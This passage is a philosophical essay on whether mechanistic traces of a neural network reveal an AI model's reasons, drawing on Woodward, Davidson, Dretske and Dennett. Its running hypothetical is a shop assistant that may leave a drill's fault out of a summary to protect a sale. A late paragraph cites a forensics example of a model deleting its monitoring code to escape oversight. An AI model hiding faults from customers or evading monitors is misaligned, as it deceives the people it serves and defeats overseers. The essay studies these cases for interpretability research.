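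Woodward admits that complete irrelevance is unusual. Often the lower-level details matter only in rare states, or only outside the range of values we are likely to meet, and he thinks we can then reasonably leave them out. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to cases where fixing the higher-level facts makes some details irrelevant but not others. Woodward expects psychology to be like this. Even given what someone believes and wants, facts about her neurons may affect what she does, and an explanation that includes both will be better than a purely psychological one.

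The drill summary also looks like a mixed case, since the residual affected the odds even with brevity held fixed. Someone who reports only that the assistant was being brief leaves out the residual's effect.

There may also be no suitable higher-level variable. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that if large-scale behaviour always depended on microscopic detail, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer. They call this possibility "model chaos". Physical systems mostly don't behave this way, but training does not guarantee the same for networks. Perhaps nothing simpler than the full set of activations predicts when an assistant will leave a fault out of a summary. The assistant would then have no reason of the kind this view describes, even if its summaries looked reasonable.

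### Too specific or nearly empty

Franklin-Hall argues, against defenders of proportionality, that it fails to favour higher-level explanations when taken literally, and that anything added to fix this makes it favour explanations so general that they are "virtually vacuous".

Her argument is aimed at Woodward's 2010 definition, on which an explanation should accurately convey when the alternative outcomes would occur and should not distinguish between states of the cause that lead to the same outcome. Suppose a variable has just two values, scarlet and cyan, and Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. The explanation that she pecked because the target was scarlet rather than cyan is accurate, and its two values lead to different outcomes. It meets the definition as well as the explanation in terms of red does, although it leaves out every other colour. Comparing a unit at 7.3 with the same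 unit at zero is just like comparing scarlet with cyan.

The obvious repair, requiring the variable to cover all the possibilities, would make the explanation too broad. Sophie would also peck if someone tickled her or offered her food, so the variable's two values would be "red target, or tickling, or food" and "none of these". Proportionality would then lead us to say that she pecked because one of these things happened. For the shop's assistant, the equivalent would be that it was keeping the summary short, or judged the fault irrelevant, or wanted to hide it. That may be true, but it would be useless to the owner, who wants to know which.

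Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends Woodward's approach by arguing that the point of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Scarlet rather than cyan" identifies too few of them. The long disjunction covers every route to pecking but doesn't identify which factor we could have changed on this occasion. "Red" identifies the target's colour as the factor to change and specifies which colours would have made a difference.

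Woodward's 2018 reply is similar. The colour of the target and the tickling are separate variables, since an experimenter can change either one without the other. The experimenter can also block their effects separately. For example, blindfolding Sophie would stop her responding to colours but not to tickling. If we merge the two into one variable, we lose this information, so the merged explanation represents less of what the pecking depends on.

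I find this convincing for Sophie, and it suggests useful experiments for the engineer. If keeping the summary short and hiding the fault are different aims, it should be possible to interfere with one without affecting the other. Removing the length limit should weaken the aim of brevity, and replacing the fault with an equally long but harmless detail should remove the reason for concealment. An explanation that treats the two aims as one variable would miss the difference between these experiments. However, the reply assumes that we already know which variables are distinct. We do for pigeons, but with a network that nobody fully understands, we may still be trying to find out whether brevity and concealment are separate aims.

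### Whether the coarser cause is the only true one

To exclude the firing pattern as a cause of the monkey's reach, List and Menzies need disproportionate causal claims to be false. It is not enough for proportionate explanations to be better.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raise an objection that Woodward accepts. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. On some occasion X is 3 and Y is 6. X did not have to be 3 for this to happen, since 22 would have had the same result, but it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6. Likewise, the unit's value of 7.3 caused the assistant to stop on that run, even though a value of 6 would have had the same effect.

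McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, shows that the strict standard would make most of what we ordinarily say about causes false. Hemlock killed Socrates, but another poison would have killed him too, so the standard counts the poison, rather than the hemlock, as the cause of his death. It also implies that a dog's bark did not wake the baby, since any loud noise would have.

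McDonnell's other main example involves a backup. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she had not thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window, but it fails List and Menzies' second test because the window would have broken without it. "A child threw the rock" passes. Woodward's theory gives the right answer because it lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw and ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw.

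Networks can have backups as well. Suppose one unit keeps the drill summary short, and another would take over if the first were silenced. By the strict standard, the summary was short because one or the other unit was active, and the active unit itself was not the cause. An engineer trying to repair the assistant would not accept this. She would freeze the second unit, silence the first and conclude that the first had been responsible.

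A weaker version of proportionality avoids these results by treating proportionality as a virtue of explanations, not a condition that causal claims must meet to be true. McDonnell prefers this version but argues that it can't answer Kim, whose argument was about causation. If both scarlet and red cause the pecking, then both the firing pattern and the intention cause the reach, so one event again has two sufficient causes.

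How much this matters depends on what we wanted proportionality for. The owner asked for an explanation of why the fault was missing, and the weaker version still helps us choose which one to give her. But it doesn't show that aims are causes. To show that, we have to reject the exclusion principle directly, as an interventionist can, on the grounds that the aim and the units do not compete as independent causes. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* cautions that showing a higher-level state to be causally relevant, even though the lower-level one is sufficient, does not yet show that having two sufficient causes is harmless.

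Giving up the idea that mental causes compete with their physical realizers also makes room for mental causes that are disproportionate to their effects. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that there are such causes and that accounts on which the two compete can't allow for them. Suppose a commuter leaves work because she believes her train goes at 6:02. She would have left at the same moment if she had believed it went at 6:01 or 6:03. The proportionate cause is her belief that it would leave at about six, but her reason was that it left at 6:02. Looking for the proportionate cause therefore leads to something more general than her reason.

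### What Woodward concedes to the unit-level view

In 2018 Woodward replaced his definition with one that applies to explanations that already meet his basic condition for causation. Among these, other things being equal, we should prefer those that more fully represent how the outcome depends on its causes. An explanation can fall short by citing a dependence that does not exist, or by omitting one that does. Citing "scarlet" omits the fact that Sophie also pecks at crimson. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan omits nearly all of how her pecking depends on color.

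Under the revised definition, unnecessary distinctions no longer count against an explanation. Suppose a chart lists every shade and whether Sophie pecks at it. The chart separates scarlet from crimson, which she treats alike, but it still shows exactly what her pecking depends on. Woodward accepts that the chart explains her pecking as well as "red" does. Proportionality therefore allows the coarser description but does not require it. Blanchard has doubts about this change and still regards "red" as the better explanation.

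This concedes a lot to anyone who favours explanations in terms of units. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes it as giving up the ambition to show that higher-level explanations are objectively superior. The engineer can now say that a complete account of the activations, listing the output for each combination, would be just as good as an account that mentioned an aim.

Woodward limits the concession by insisting that we compare only explanations that someone can produce. Share prices depend on particles, but nobody has derived a price from particle physics. Richard Feynman helped to create the theory that describes electrons, yet he said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. The theory may have implied an explanation, but nobody had one until others worked it out. The best explanations we can produce of the stock market and the mind are higher-level ones.

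AI systems are an awkward case for this argument because a network's full state can be stored in a file, while nobody can write down the full state of a brain. Woodward also allows that an explanation can count as produced even if no human can follow it, so a computer might supply one. For a circuit as small as the quotation-mark one, the unit-level explanation exists, is complete enough to use, and is no worse than saying that the model remembers which mark opened the string.

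By Woodward's standard, an explanation would have to cover other activations besides those in a single run, so neither a file of weights nor the trace of one run is enough by itself. A large model has far too many combinations of activations to list, so to shorten the list, they would have to be grouped by the output they lead to. Defenders of higher-level explanation recommend this kind of grouping, although the groups might not correspond to anything we would call an aim.

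### A proportionate cause that is not a reason

Suppose the engineer finds such a group. After thousands of trials, she discovers that the shop's assistant leaves out faults when the customer's message contains the word "quick" and mentions them otherwise. The word's position, the rest of the message and the particular units that respond to the word make no difference. "The prompt contained the word 'quick'" passes both of List and Menzies' tests, and it would be hard to find a more proportionate cause. Once we know whether the word was there, further detail about the activations is irrelevant to whether the assistant mentions the faults.

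It doesn't follow that the word "quick" was the assistant's reason, or that the assistant had one. The assistant might have taken the word as a sign that the customer wanted a short answer. It might equally have learned a habit from training examples in which "quick" happened to come before short replies, and respond to the word as a knee responds to a tap. A tap of at least a certain force is a proportionate cause of a kick, but the leg doesn't kick for a reason.

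More tests would help somewhat. If a customer asks whether the drill has a quick-release chuck and the fault disappears, the assistant is probably not responding to a wish for brevity. If "I'm in a hurry" and "keep it short, please" also remove the fault, then the word "quick" was too specific, and the proportionate cause is that the customer asked for a short answer, whatever the wording. This sounds much more like a reason, but a program with a list of fifty such phrases would behave the same way for all of them, and the customer's request would be a proportionate cause of its behaviour too.

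Sophie's case raises the same difficulty. Everyone in the debate agrees that she pecked because the target was red, without needing to ask whether she took its redness as a reason to peck. Proportionality is a guide to how much detail to include when we describe what made the difference. But the assistant's reason, if it had one, was something about the customer or the drill that, from its point of view, favoured leaving out the fault.

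## The view that a reason must be something the system represents and acts on

A consideration can favour an action from someone's point of view only if she takes it to be true, and she may be mistaken. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was her infidelity, which never happened and so could not have caused anything. He was moved by a state of mind that represented her as unfaithful. Many philosophers take this as the model for reasons in general. On their view, the shop's assistant left out the battery fault for the sake of brevity only if something inside it represented, say, that the customer wanted a short answer, and that representation caused the omission.

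### Reasons that are also causes

The standard modern version of this view comes from a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, Davidson held that we explain an action by giving the agent's primary reason, which is a desire for some end together with a belief that the action would achieve it. The desire and belief must cause the action and also make it intelligible by showing what the agent saw in it.

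Some of Davidson's opponents thought that a reason only had to make the action intelligible. But suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get one there, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire would make the trip intelligible. According to Davidson, the only way to explain why just the first is his reason is that the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not.

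So tracing causes can help identify the reason a system acted on. Suppose the assistant represents both that the customer wants a short answer and that the fault would put her off. Either would make sense of the omission. The engineer can't tell which one the assistant acted on by asking which is more sensible, but she might find out by experimenting on the network.

Other philosophers draw the distinction without appealing to causes. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy. These philosophers take such facts to show that she ate it for her health, and they deny that the facts depend on causal relations between her mental states and her movements. An interventionist would still call them causal facts, but the engineer would run the same tests whoever was right.

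### The climber's grip

In 1973 Davidson described a case in which a belief and a desire make sense of what happens and cause it, but are not the reason for it. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. He does not let go on purpose. The philosopher Bill Brewer says that the climber's letting go depends causally on the belief and desire, but that they are not why he does it.

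A physiologist who knew what every state of the climber's brain represented could trace the pathway from the desire and belief to the hands. The desire was also a difference-maker, because without it his grip would have stayed firm. But anyone who took the trace to show his reason for letting go would be wrongly accusing him of deliberately killing a man.

Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, notes that replacing the belief and desire with an intention does not solve the problem, since forming the intention might be what unnerves the climber. A more promising repair is to consider how the movement would respond if circumstances changed. Someone who lets go on purpose opens his hands wider if the rope is sticky and tries something else if he notices a safety latch at his hips, while the unnerved climber does neither. Harry Frankfurt proposed that something must guide the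 movement while it happens, not merely set it off.

The engineer could look for the same sensitivity in the assistant. Suppose one of its units represents that the customer wants a short answer, but ends the summary only because the unit's direction in activation space happens to overlap with the direction that favours stopping. The assistant would then stop even when two more words would have covered the fault, or when stopping left the summary useless. An assistant that left out the fault in order to be brief should adapt, for example by mentioning the fault if two words were enough, or by dropping the weight of the drill to make room for something more important.

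Davidson said that the causal chain from a reason to an action must follow "the right sort of route", and he doubted that anyone could specify which routes are right. Keil agrees, because he thinks there is no natural difference between normal and deviant chains. He compares them to the effects of a medicine, where a side effect differs from the main effect only in that nobody wanted it. If so, the engineer can't work out which routes are right by making her trace more detailed. Testing how the behaviour adapts is probably her best guide, although it doesn't define the right sort of route.

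### What triggered the behaviour and what set it up

Fred Dretske, who developed his account in a 1988 book, thought that reasons have much of their causal effect before the occasion on which someone acts. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, he distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor to move. The hardware and the program are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. In an animal, electrical and chemical events trigger behaviour, but Dretske argues that how the animal represents the world can be a structuring cause.

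Suppose a bird learns to avoid striped caterpillars. A brain state occurs when stripes are in view, and learning gives that state control over whether the bird turns away. The state gains that control because it indicates stripes. After that, chemistry is enough to make the bird turn away, but what the state indicates explains why the chemistry is arranged that way.

A trace through a neural network shows what triggered an output and which weights were involved, but not why training gave the weights those values. The people who graded the assistant's practice summaries may have preferred the ones that kept to the length limit. Or the shop may have rewarded summaries that led to sales, and those that left out the drills' faults sold more drills. Either history could have given the brevity unit its contribution of 1.4, but only the first would support the claim that the unit affects the output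 because it indicates a wish for brevity.

Critics of Dretske object that the real structuring causes may not be facts about meaning. This is a serious worry for networks, because training strengthens whatever reduces error, including accidental associations such as the one between "quick" and short replies. Some connections do not even reduce error, and Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic examined these in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026).

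Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Its parts pass information through a list of only 256 numbers, which thousands of tokens and features share. The researchers multiplied the matrices along each route to calculate how strongly each part directly affects every other part. They call these products virtual weights, and the model has about 331 million of them. Training cannot set so many independently, so some become large as a by-product of others. Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

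In one example, the model had to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the correct continuation after the token "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other pathways easily outweigh it, and its effect is about a thousand times smaller than the effect of the most effective weights from the same token.

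The researchers identified interference with two measurements. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how far the output probabilities would shift without it, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is the average change in prediction error when they remove it:

helpfulness(w) = average of (error without w − error with w)

A negative value means the model predicts better without the weight. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% were dead. That leaves about 40% with a negative average, but many of the individual estimates were too close to zero to tell harm from no effect. The total benefit in the sample was also about 13 times the total harm. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the model's error by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

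An exact list of contributions would correctly include the one toward "utions". But that connection exists because the model had to fit too many connections through too narrow a channel, not because of anything about what follows "IN". Some of the brevity unit's 1.4 could have arisen in the same way. That part would be a real cause of the omission, but it would have nothing to do with anyone's wish for a short answer.

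A connection that improves predictions on the training text is probably there because of that improvement, so helpfulness gives the engineer indirect evidence about training. But helpfulness describes the finished network, and a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers also say their measurements do not scale well to frontier models.

### Three conditions for representing something

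Davidson and Dretske both need some way of saying what an inner state represents. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, and describes how to test for them:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
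- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To carry information about a property is to reduce uncertainty about it. In symbols, the information that an activation h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at h, and H(Z | h) measures what remains afterwards. Suppose half of the shop's requests call for a short answer, so that H(Z) is one bit. If the brevity unit is on for 90% of those requests and 10% of the others, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and the unit carries about 0.53. In practice, Harding would train a probe and try it on new examples. The engineer can do this without intervening on anything inside the network, so information is a matter of correlation. The unit may well carry information about other things too, as it would if the concept leaked.

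Use is harder to test. Setting the brevity unit to zero showed that the network uses the unit, but not which of the information in it the network uses. Harding's test is to remove the information about one property, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether the system does its task less well. The engineer might collect requests in which the next fact is equally off-putting and shuffle the brevity unit's values among them. The values would still reflect how off-putting the facts were, but no longer which users wanted a short answer. If the assistant then stopped matching its summaries to the lengths people asked for, it must have been using the information about length.

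On this view, causal data can provide most of the evidence needed to identify a system's reasons. But nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways they might read it, and leaves open which probes qualify. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) raises a similar difficulty for testing whether a model uses something as a belief, because the model's overall algorithm remains opaque.

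Misrepresentation is the condition that causal data alone cannot establish. Suppose the brevity unit comes on when a customer has asked for as much detail as possible. We could say that it wrongly represents her as wanting a short answer, or that it correctly represents something broader, such as "either she wants a short answer or the next fact would put her off". Both descriptions fit the same activations and effects, but only the first involves a mistake.

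Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the problem in terms of algorithms. If a network follows a simple algorithm on every input but one, we can say either that it misrepresents that input or that it perfectly follows a slightly more complicated algorithm. They suggest that to speak of misrepresentation, we have to prefer some causal abstractions over others that may be more accurate. We might prefer the simple algorithm because it is a better basis for prediction, or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it. In the drill case, the shop would be treating the omission as an error if it retrained the assistant after complaints, but not if it welcomed the extra sales.

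Some philosophers would drop this condition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representation and misrepresentation do not line up with success and failure. A driver who consistently reads an accurate map of Toronto upside down will get lost, while one who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. Yetman instead requires an internal state to carry information that the system can exploit, and to play a causal role in behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions. This may be enough for representation in general. But an account of reasons must allow for the possibility of error, because people like Othello act on things that are false.

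Even a unit that met all of Harding's conditions might not give the assistant a reason. Those conditions concern representations in parts of a system, and the parts of a person's visual system that detect edges represent edges without giving her any reason to act. Davidson's account requires a desire as well as a belief. A unit that represents that the customer wants a short answer supplies, at most, something like the belief. The assistant would also need a state that plays the role of wanting to give the customer what she wants, and the two would have to lead to the omission in the right way.

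### Content that depends on the world outside

Hilary Putnam argued that what a thought is about can depend on facts outside the thinker. In his story, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different substance that looks and tastes like water. Someone on Earth who reaches for a glass wants water, while her internally identical double on Twin Earth wants the other substance.

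The shop's assistant could have a double too. Suppose a tester runs a second copy on the same text, but has invented the drill and the customer. Every activation matches, even though some of the activations in the shop concern a fault in a real product and the test involves no product. Inspecting the network could not distinguish the two cases. Since both copies write the same three sentences, one might also conclude that the activations do all the causing and that what they are about does none. Dretske's structuring causes raise a similar difficulty, because two networks with identical weights could have had different training.

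In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo replies to the claim that content causes nothing. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. The woman's inner state screens off her desire for water, since her double reached for the glass without that desire. But Yablo's proportionality requirement, which he illustrated with the pigeon, rules out a candidate cause only if one of its own parts screens it off. A "thick" desire includes a detailed inner state as a part, and Yablo allows that it may fail this test. A "thin" desire involves too little inner detail to include that state, so proportionality gives no grounds for rejecting it as a cause.

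To reject it, we would need a much stronger rule that Yablo calls superproportionality, under which a cause must screen off every other candidate and no other candidate may screen it off. Almost nothing would pass. If each comparison is as likely to go one way as the other, Yablo calculates the chance that n candidates all fail as

(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

The formula gives 56% for two candidates, 82% for three and 98% for five. It treats the candidates' failures as independent, which they are not, because at most one candidate can pass. Correcting for this changes the figures only slightly, to 50%, 81% and 98%. Because the rule so often leaves an event with no cause at all, it is a poor reason to think that content causes nothing.

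Yablo also suggests how content could be the better cause, but leaves the details for later. A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. Its brain could have realized that desire in many ways, and Quine thought that no manageable anatomical description would cover them all. In another of Yablo's examples, a contestant wins a game show because her beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. She would still have won if the facts had been different and her beliefs had changed with them, so her win depended on the match between the two.

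The game-show example applies well to an assistant that usually quotes the right price, because the assistant's states match the product file and would still match if the prices changed. The example is less helpful for a single omission, where the same activations would have produced the same sentences whatever they were about. The cat example may also be weaker for networks than for brains. If one direction in activation space always carries "the customer wants a short answer", an engineer can describe what those occasions have in common without mentioning customers. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear description, so compact descriptions of this kind may be common.

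Yablo has therefore shown that no sensible general principle prevents content from causing behaviour, but not that any particular content caused a particular output. His reply also doesn't help anyone find the content by examining a system's internals.

The engineer can also look outside the network, at the shop's instructions, the product file, the customer's message and perhaps the training records. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers of neuroscience have long argued that understanding a part means studying how it contributes to behaviour in context. How far she needs to look depends on the content in question. "The prompt sets a three-sentence limit" concerns text that the network receives, while "The customer would be put off by the fault" concerns a person to whom the network has access only through text.

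### Whether language models represent anything

Yetman argues that the "look-up table view" of language models fails in at least some cases. On this view, which sceptics have put forward, the models store patterns from their training text and recombine them. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It made legal moves 99.99% of the time. When they retrained it without a quarter of the possible game sequences, its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time on a full range of games, which a table of memorized sequences could not explain.

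Another experiment gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes computers use for colours. The model then named colours from a different part of the spectrum, and the right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated all the pairings, so that the individual pairs were unfamiliar but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. With random pairings, it was 13%. The model seems to have drawn on the structure of the colour space, although Yetman cautions that such tests do not prove that a system uses representations.

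A sceptic can reply that models retrieve approximate matches instead of exact ones. A crude translation program could translate "kitty" as *chaton* without ever having seen the word, because it shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman answers that such a system has to compare the new word with stored features, and that these features are plausibly representations. This seems right, but it also shows that a representation may be as simple as a stored letter pair.

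*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Harding's conditions are stricter, and a small network that Geiger and colleagues discuss comes closer to meeting them. The network determines whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. After rotating its activation space, the researchers found variables for whether each pair matched, and changing these variables had the effects that the algorithm predicts. But Geiger and colleagues can say what the variables mean only because they assume that the inputs and outputs already mean something.

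Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, doubts that language models represent the world directly, and argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers have constructed. His argument concerns what a whole model represents, in the way that a scientific model represents its target, so it does not rule out representations in the model's parts. But it suggests that the brevity unit might represent only that text of this kind calls for a short continuation, not that a customer wants one. Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the world or only features of text. Harding mentions a proposal that models could come to represent the world through later training on tasks that involve it. If so, an assistant trained on how real customers responded might be more likely to represent the world.

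The case that some language models contain representations is now fairly strong. There is weaker support for the claim that they have the beliefs and desires Davidson's account requires, and Yetman deliberately leaves that question open. To settle it for the shop's assistant, an engineer would have to find out whether the same apparent belief also affected its other answers, and whether the assistant stopped keeping the summary short when a short one would no longer give the customer what she wanted.

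## The view that reasons are patterns in what a system would do

Both of those tests concern what the assistant does, and an engineer could run them without reading any activations. Some philosophers think a system's reasons involve nothing beyond how it behaves and would behave. On their view, to have a belief or an aim is to behave in ways that someone could predict accurately and simply by attributing that belief or aim to the system. The shop's assistant left out the fault for brevity if the aim of being brief is part of the best short account of its summaries in general, including those it would have written for other customers and under other instructions.

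The best-known defence of this view is Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). It rests on a distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do, which Dennett called stances. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we rely on what its parts are for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) gives the example of a chess computer. Anyone who knows the rules and assumes that the computer wants to win can rank the 20 or 30 available moves and expect one of the best few. Tracing the current through the chips would give a more accurate prediction but take an absurd amount of work.

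### A chess player with nothing hidden

Dennett's main example, the Game of Life, is more transparent than any neural network. Invented by the mathematician John Conway, it is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell turns off or stays off. That rule is the grid's entire physics, and every cell is visible.

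Small groups of cells called gliders move across the grid, and other small groups called eaters destroy them. In principle, someone could assemble such pieces into a universal computer and program it to play chess against itself. According to an estimate that Dennett quotes, a self-reproducing machine that included such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the machine would fill a screen three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see the whole screen would see only a glow.

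A viewer who didn't know the grid was a computer could still calculate its every future state without ever learning that it was playing chess. Another viewer, who had worked out which groups of cells stand for which moves, could look for white's best move and use it to predict the next stream of gliders. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. But she would only have to think a little about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

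So a complete causal pathway isn't enough to know why the machine made a move, because the first viewer has the pathway and misses the reason. It isn't necessary either, since chess players work out each other's reasons without any access to the brain. An engineer with only a trace of the drill summary is in the first viewer's position.

Robert Nozick objected that beings clever enough to calculate everything from physics would not need to attribute beliefs and aims to anyone. As *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts, Dennett replied that such beings would still miss a real pattern. He imagined Martians who predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. They miss the pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett's reply is very close to Woodward's point about irrelevant detail, and an interventionist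 could accept it without accepting the rest of Dennett's view.

### What makes a pattern real

Dennett uses an idea from data compression to answer the worry that an aim is a convenient fiction if it is only something that helps us predict. On his account, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture is a row of black bars, a short rule describes it. The rule is still useful if it gets nine dots wrong, because each exception takes only ten bits to identify, or about 90 bits in total. A random picture has no description shorter than the full list.

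"It keeps summaries short" could be a real pattern in this sense, even with a fair number of exceptions. Dennett also insists that such patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing the colour of its lettering, so what people come to believe makes a difference to what they do.

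Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour reflects a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes can add up to orderly behaviour even if none of them contains the rule that the behaviour follows. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but nothing in the bird represents those principles. Natural selection shaped the wings, and training might similarly give a network a consistent aim that no unit represents. Dennett's view differs here from Dretske's, which requires an inner state that indicates something about the world and controls behaviour because it does. Davidson held that reasons cause actions, but Dennett counts him as an ally against Fodor because neither Dennett nor Davidson thinks that each belief has to be a separate thing in the head.

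A difficulty for this view is that two patterns can be equally real. In another of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behavior well and treat their errors as noise. Brown's theory predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones's does not. Even if she does, Dennett thinks Brown's theory need not be the better one, because Jones may have been right just as often elsewhere. There may be no further fact about which beliefs were really hers. For the shop's assistant, however, the engineer can invent requests on which "it keeps things short" and "it protects the sale" predict different responses. Dennett's conclusion would apply only if neither account predicted better after all such tests.

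### When an account in terms of aims is enough

Zerilli applies the intentional stance to cases such as a prisoner being refused parole because software rated him a high risk. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of the system's beliefs and aims is often enough for the prisoner to judge whether the decision was justified, provided that the explanation also predicts the system's other decisions.

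If a council banned tall buildings, residents would learn much more about why from hearing that the members thought the ban was needed to protect the parks than from seeing scans of the members' brains during the vote. The explanation must also support predictions, because we can't know that the stated considerations were the ones the council acted on unless they would lead us to expect the same result if events were replayed. Prediction isn't enough, since a perfect simulation of the council would predict every vote without revealing the reasons. We accept explanations that cite such considerations from judges and officials, whose brains are no easier to interpret than a neural network, so Zerilli sees a presumption in favour of accepting them from machines that do the same jobs.

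One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow, because its training pictures of wolves usually did. Someone who learns that it classified an animal as a wolf because of snow knows enough to reject that classification, even without knowing which units responded to the snow.

Zerilli lists cases where a deeper explanation is needed. The account of the system's beliefs may not reliably predict its behaviour, or the system may be so simple that it hardly makes decisions at all. Engineers who want to repair or control a system also need more detail. Sometimes we know what the system relied on but not how to interpret it. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. This was probably because doctors treated them more aggressively, and anyone who didn't know that could not tell whether to trust the system's recommendations.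 If nobody can explain a correlation, even a detailed account of how the system works may not help.

Zerilli also allows that an explanation can be useful when it cites something the system never receives. If age and criminal record correlate with race, then race may predict the scores of a model that is never given race. He grants that this explanation would be somewhat misleading. An interventionist would object more strongly, because changing a prisoner's race while leaving his age and record alone would not change his score. Anyone who holds that reasons are patterns in behaviour should therefore look at what the system would do under interventions as well as what it does in actual cases.

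The argument's assumption of good faith is the hardest part to extend to the shop's assistant. If a parole officer stands to gain from a prisoner's release, his decisions will be puzzling until someone discovers the connection. Zerilli sets this possibility aside for the systems he discusses, which are trained to reproduce labelled examples and are too unsophisticated to have ulterior motives. That is reasonable for software that produces risk scores, but an investigation of a language model that can plan and converse is supposed to rule out hidden motives, among other things.

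### What a chatbot wants

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the same approach to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* They defend interpretationism, the family of theories on which to have beliefs and desires is to be well explained by them. They compare beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology includes them because they help explain the geological data. The data of psychology are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour. On this view, a system can have them without structured internal representations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, likewise note that an interpretationist need not find a neuron, or anything else in particular, that corresponds to a belief.

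Goldstein and Lederman regard these beliefs and desires as real. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks more cautiously of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether the models have genuine minds. The difference matters for questions about minds, but much less for predicting what an assistant will do next.

The claim that a language model wants only to predict the next token explains very little, even though most of its training consisted of that task. It doesn't explain why the shop's assistant writes three sentences while a different assistant, running on the same model, writes ten. Goldstein and Lederman propose that each conversation involves its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, so there is no need to find one set of desires that fits everything a model writes. The aim of brevity would then belong to the assistant in this conversation,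 and would come partly from its instructions. An engineer can still gather behavioural evidence about such a short-lived agent by restarting the conversation from any point to see how it would have gone.

Researchers in model forensics, who investigate why an AI system did something alarming, adopted a similar view for practical purposes in 2026. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior in many different situations. If a model deleted the code that monitors it, for example, investigators would want to know whether it was trying to escape oversight or to make the program run faster. They would test whether the model behaves in other situations as each motivation predicts.

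Read literally, the definition counts too many things as motivations. If the shop's assistant left out faults whenever a message contained the word "quick", the word's presence would be a simple factor that explained the assistant's behaviour in many conversations, but it would not be a motivation. An interpretationist can explain that an agent that wants something should find another way to get it when the usual way is blocked, and a response to a word does not do this.

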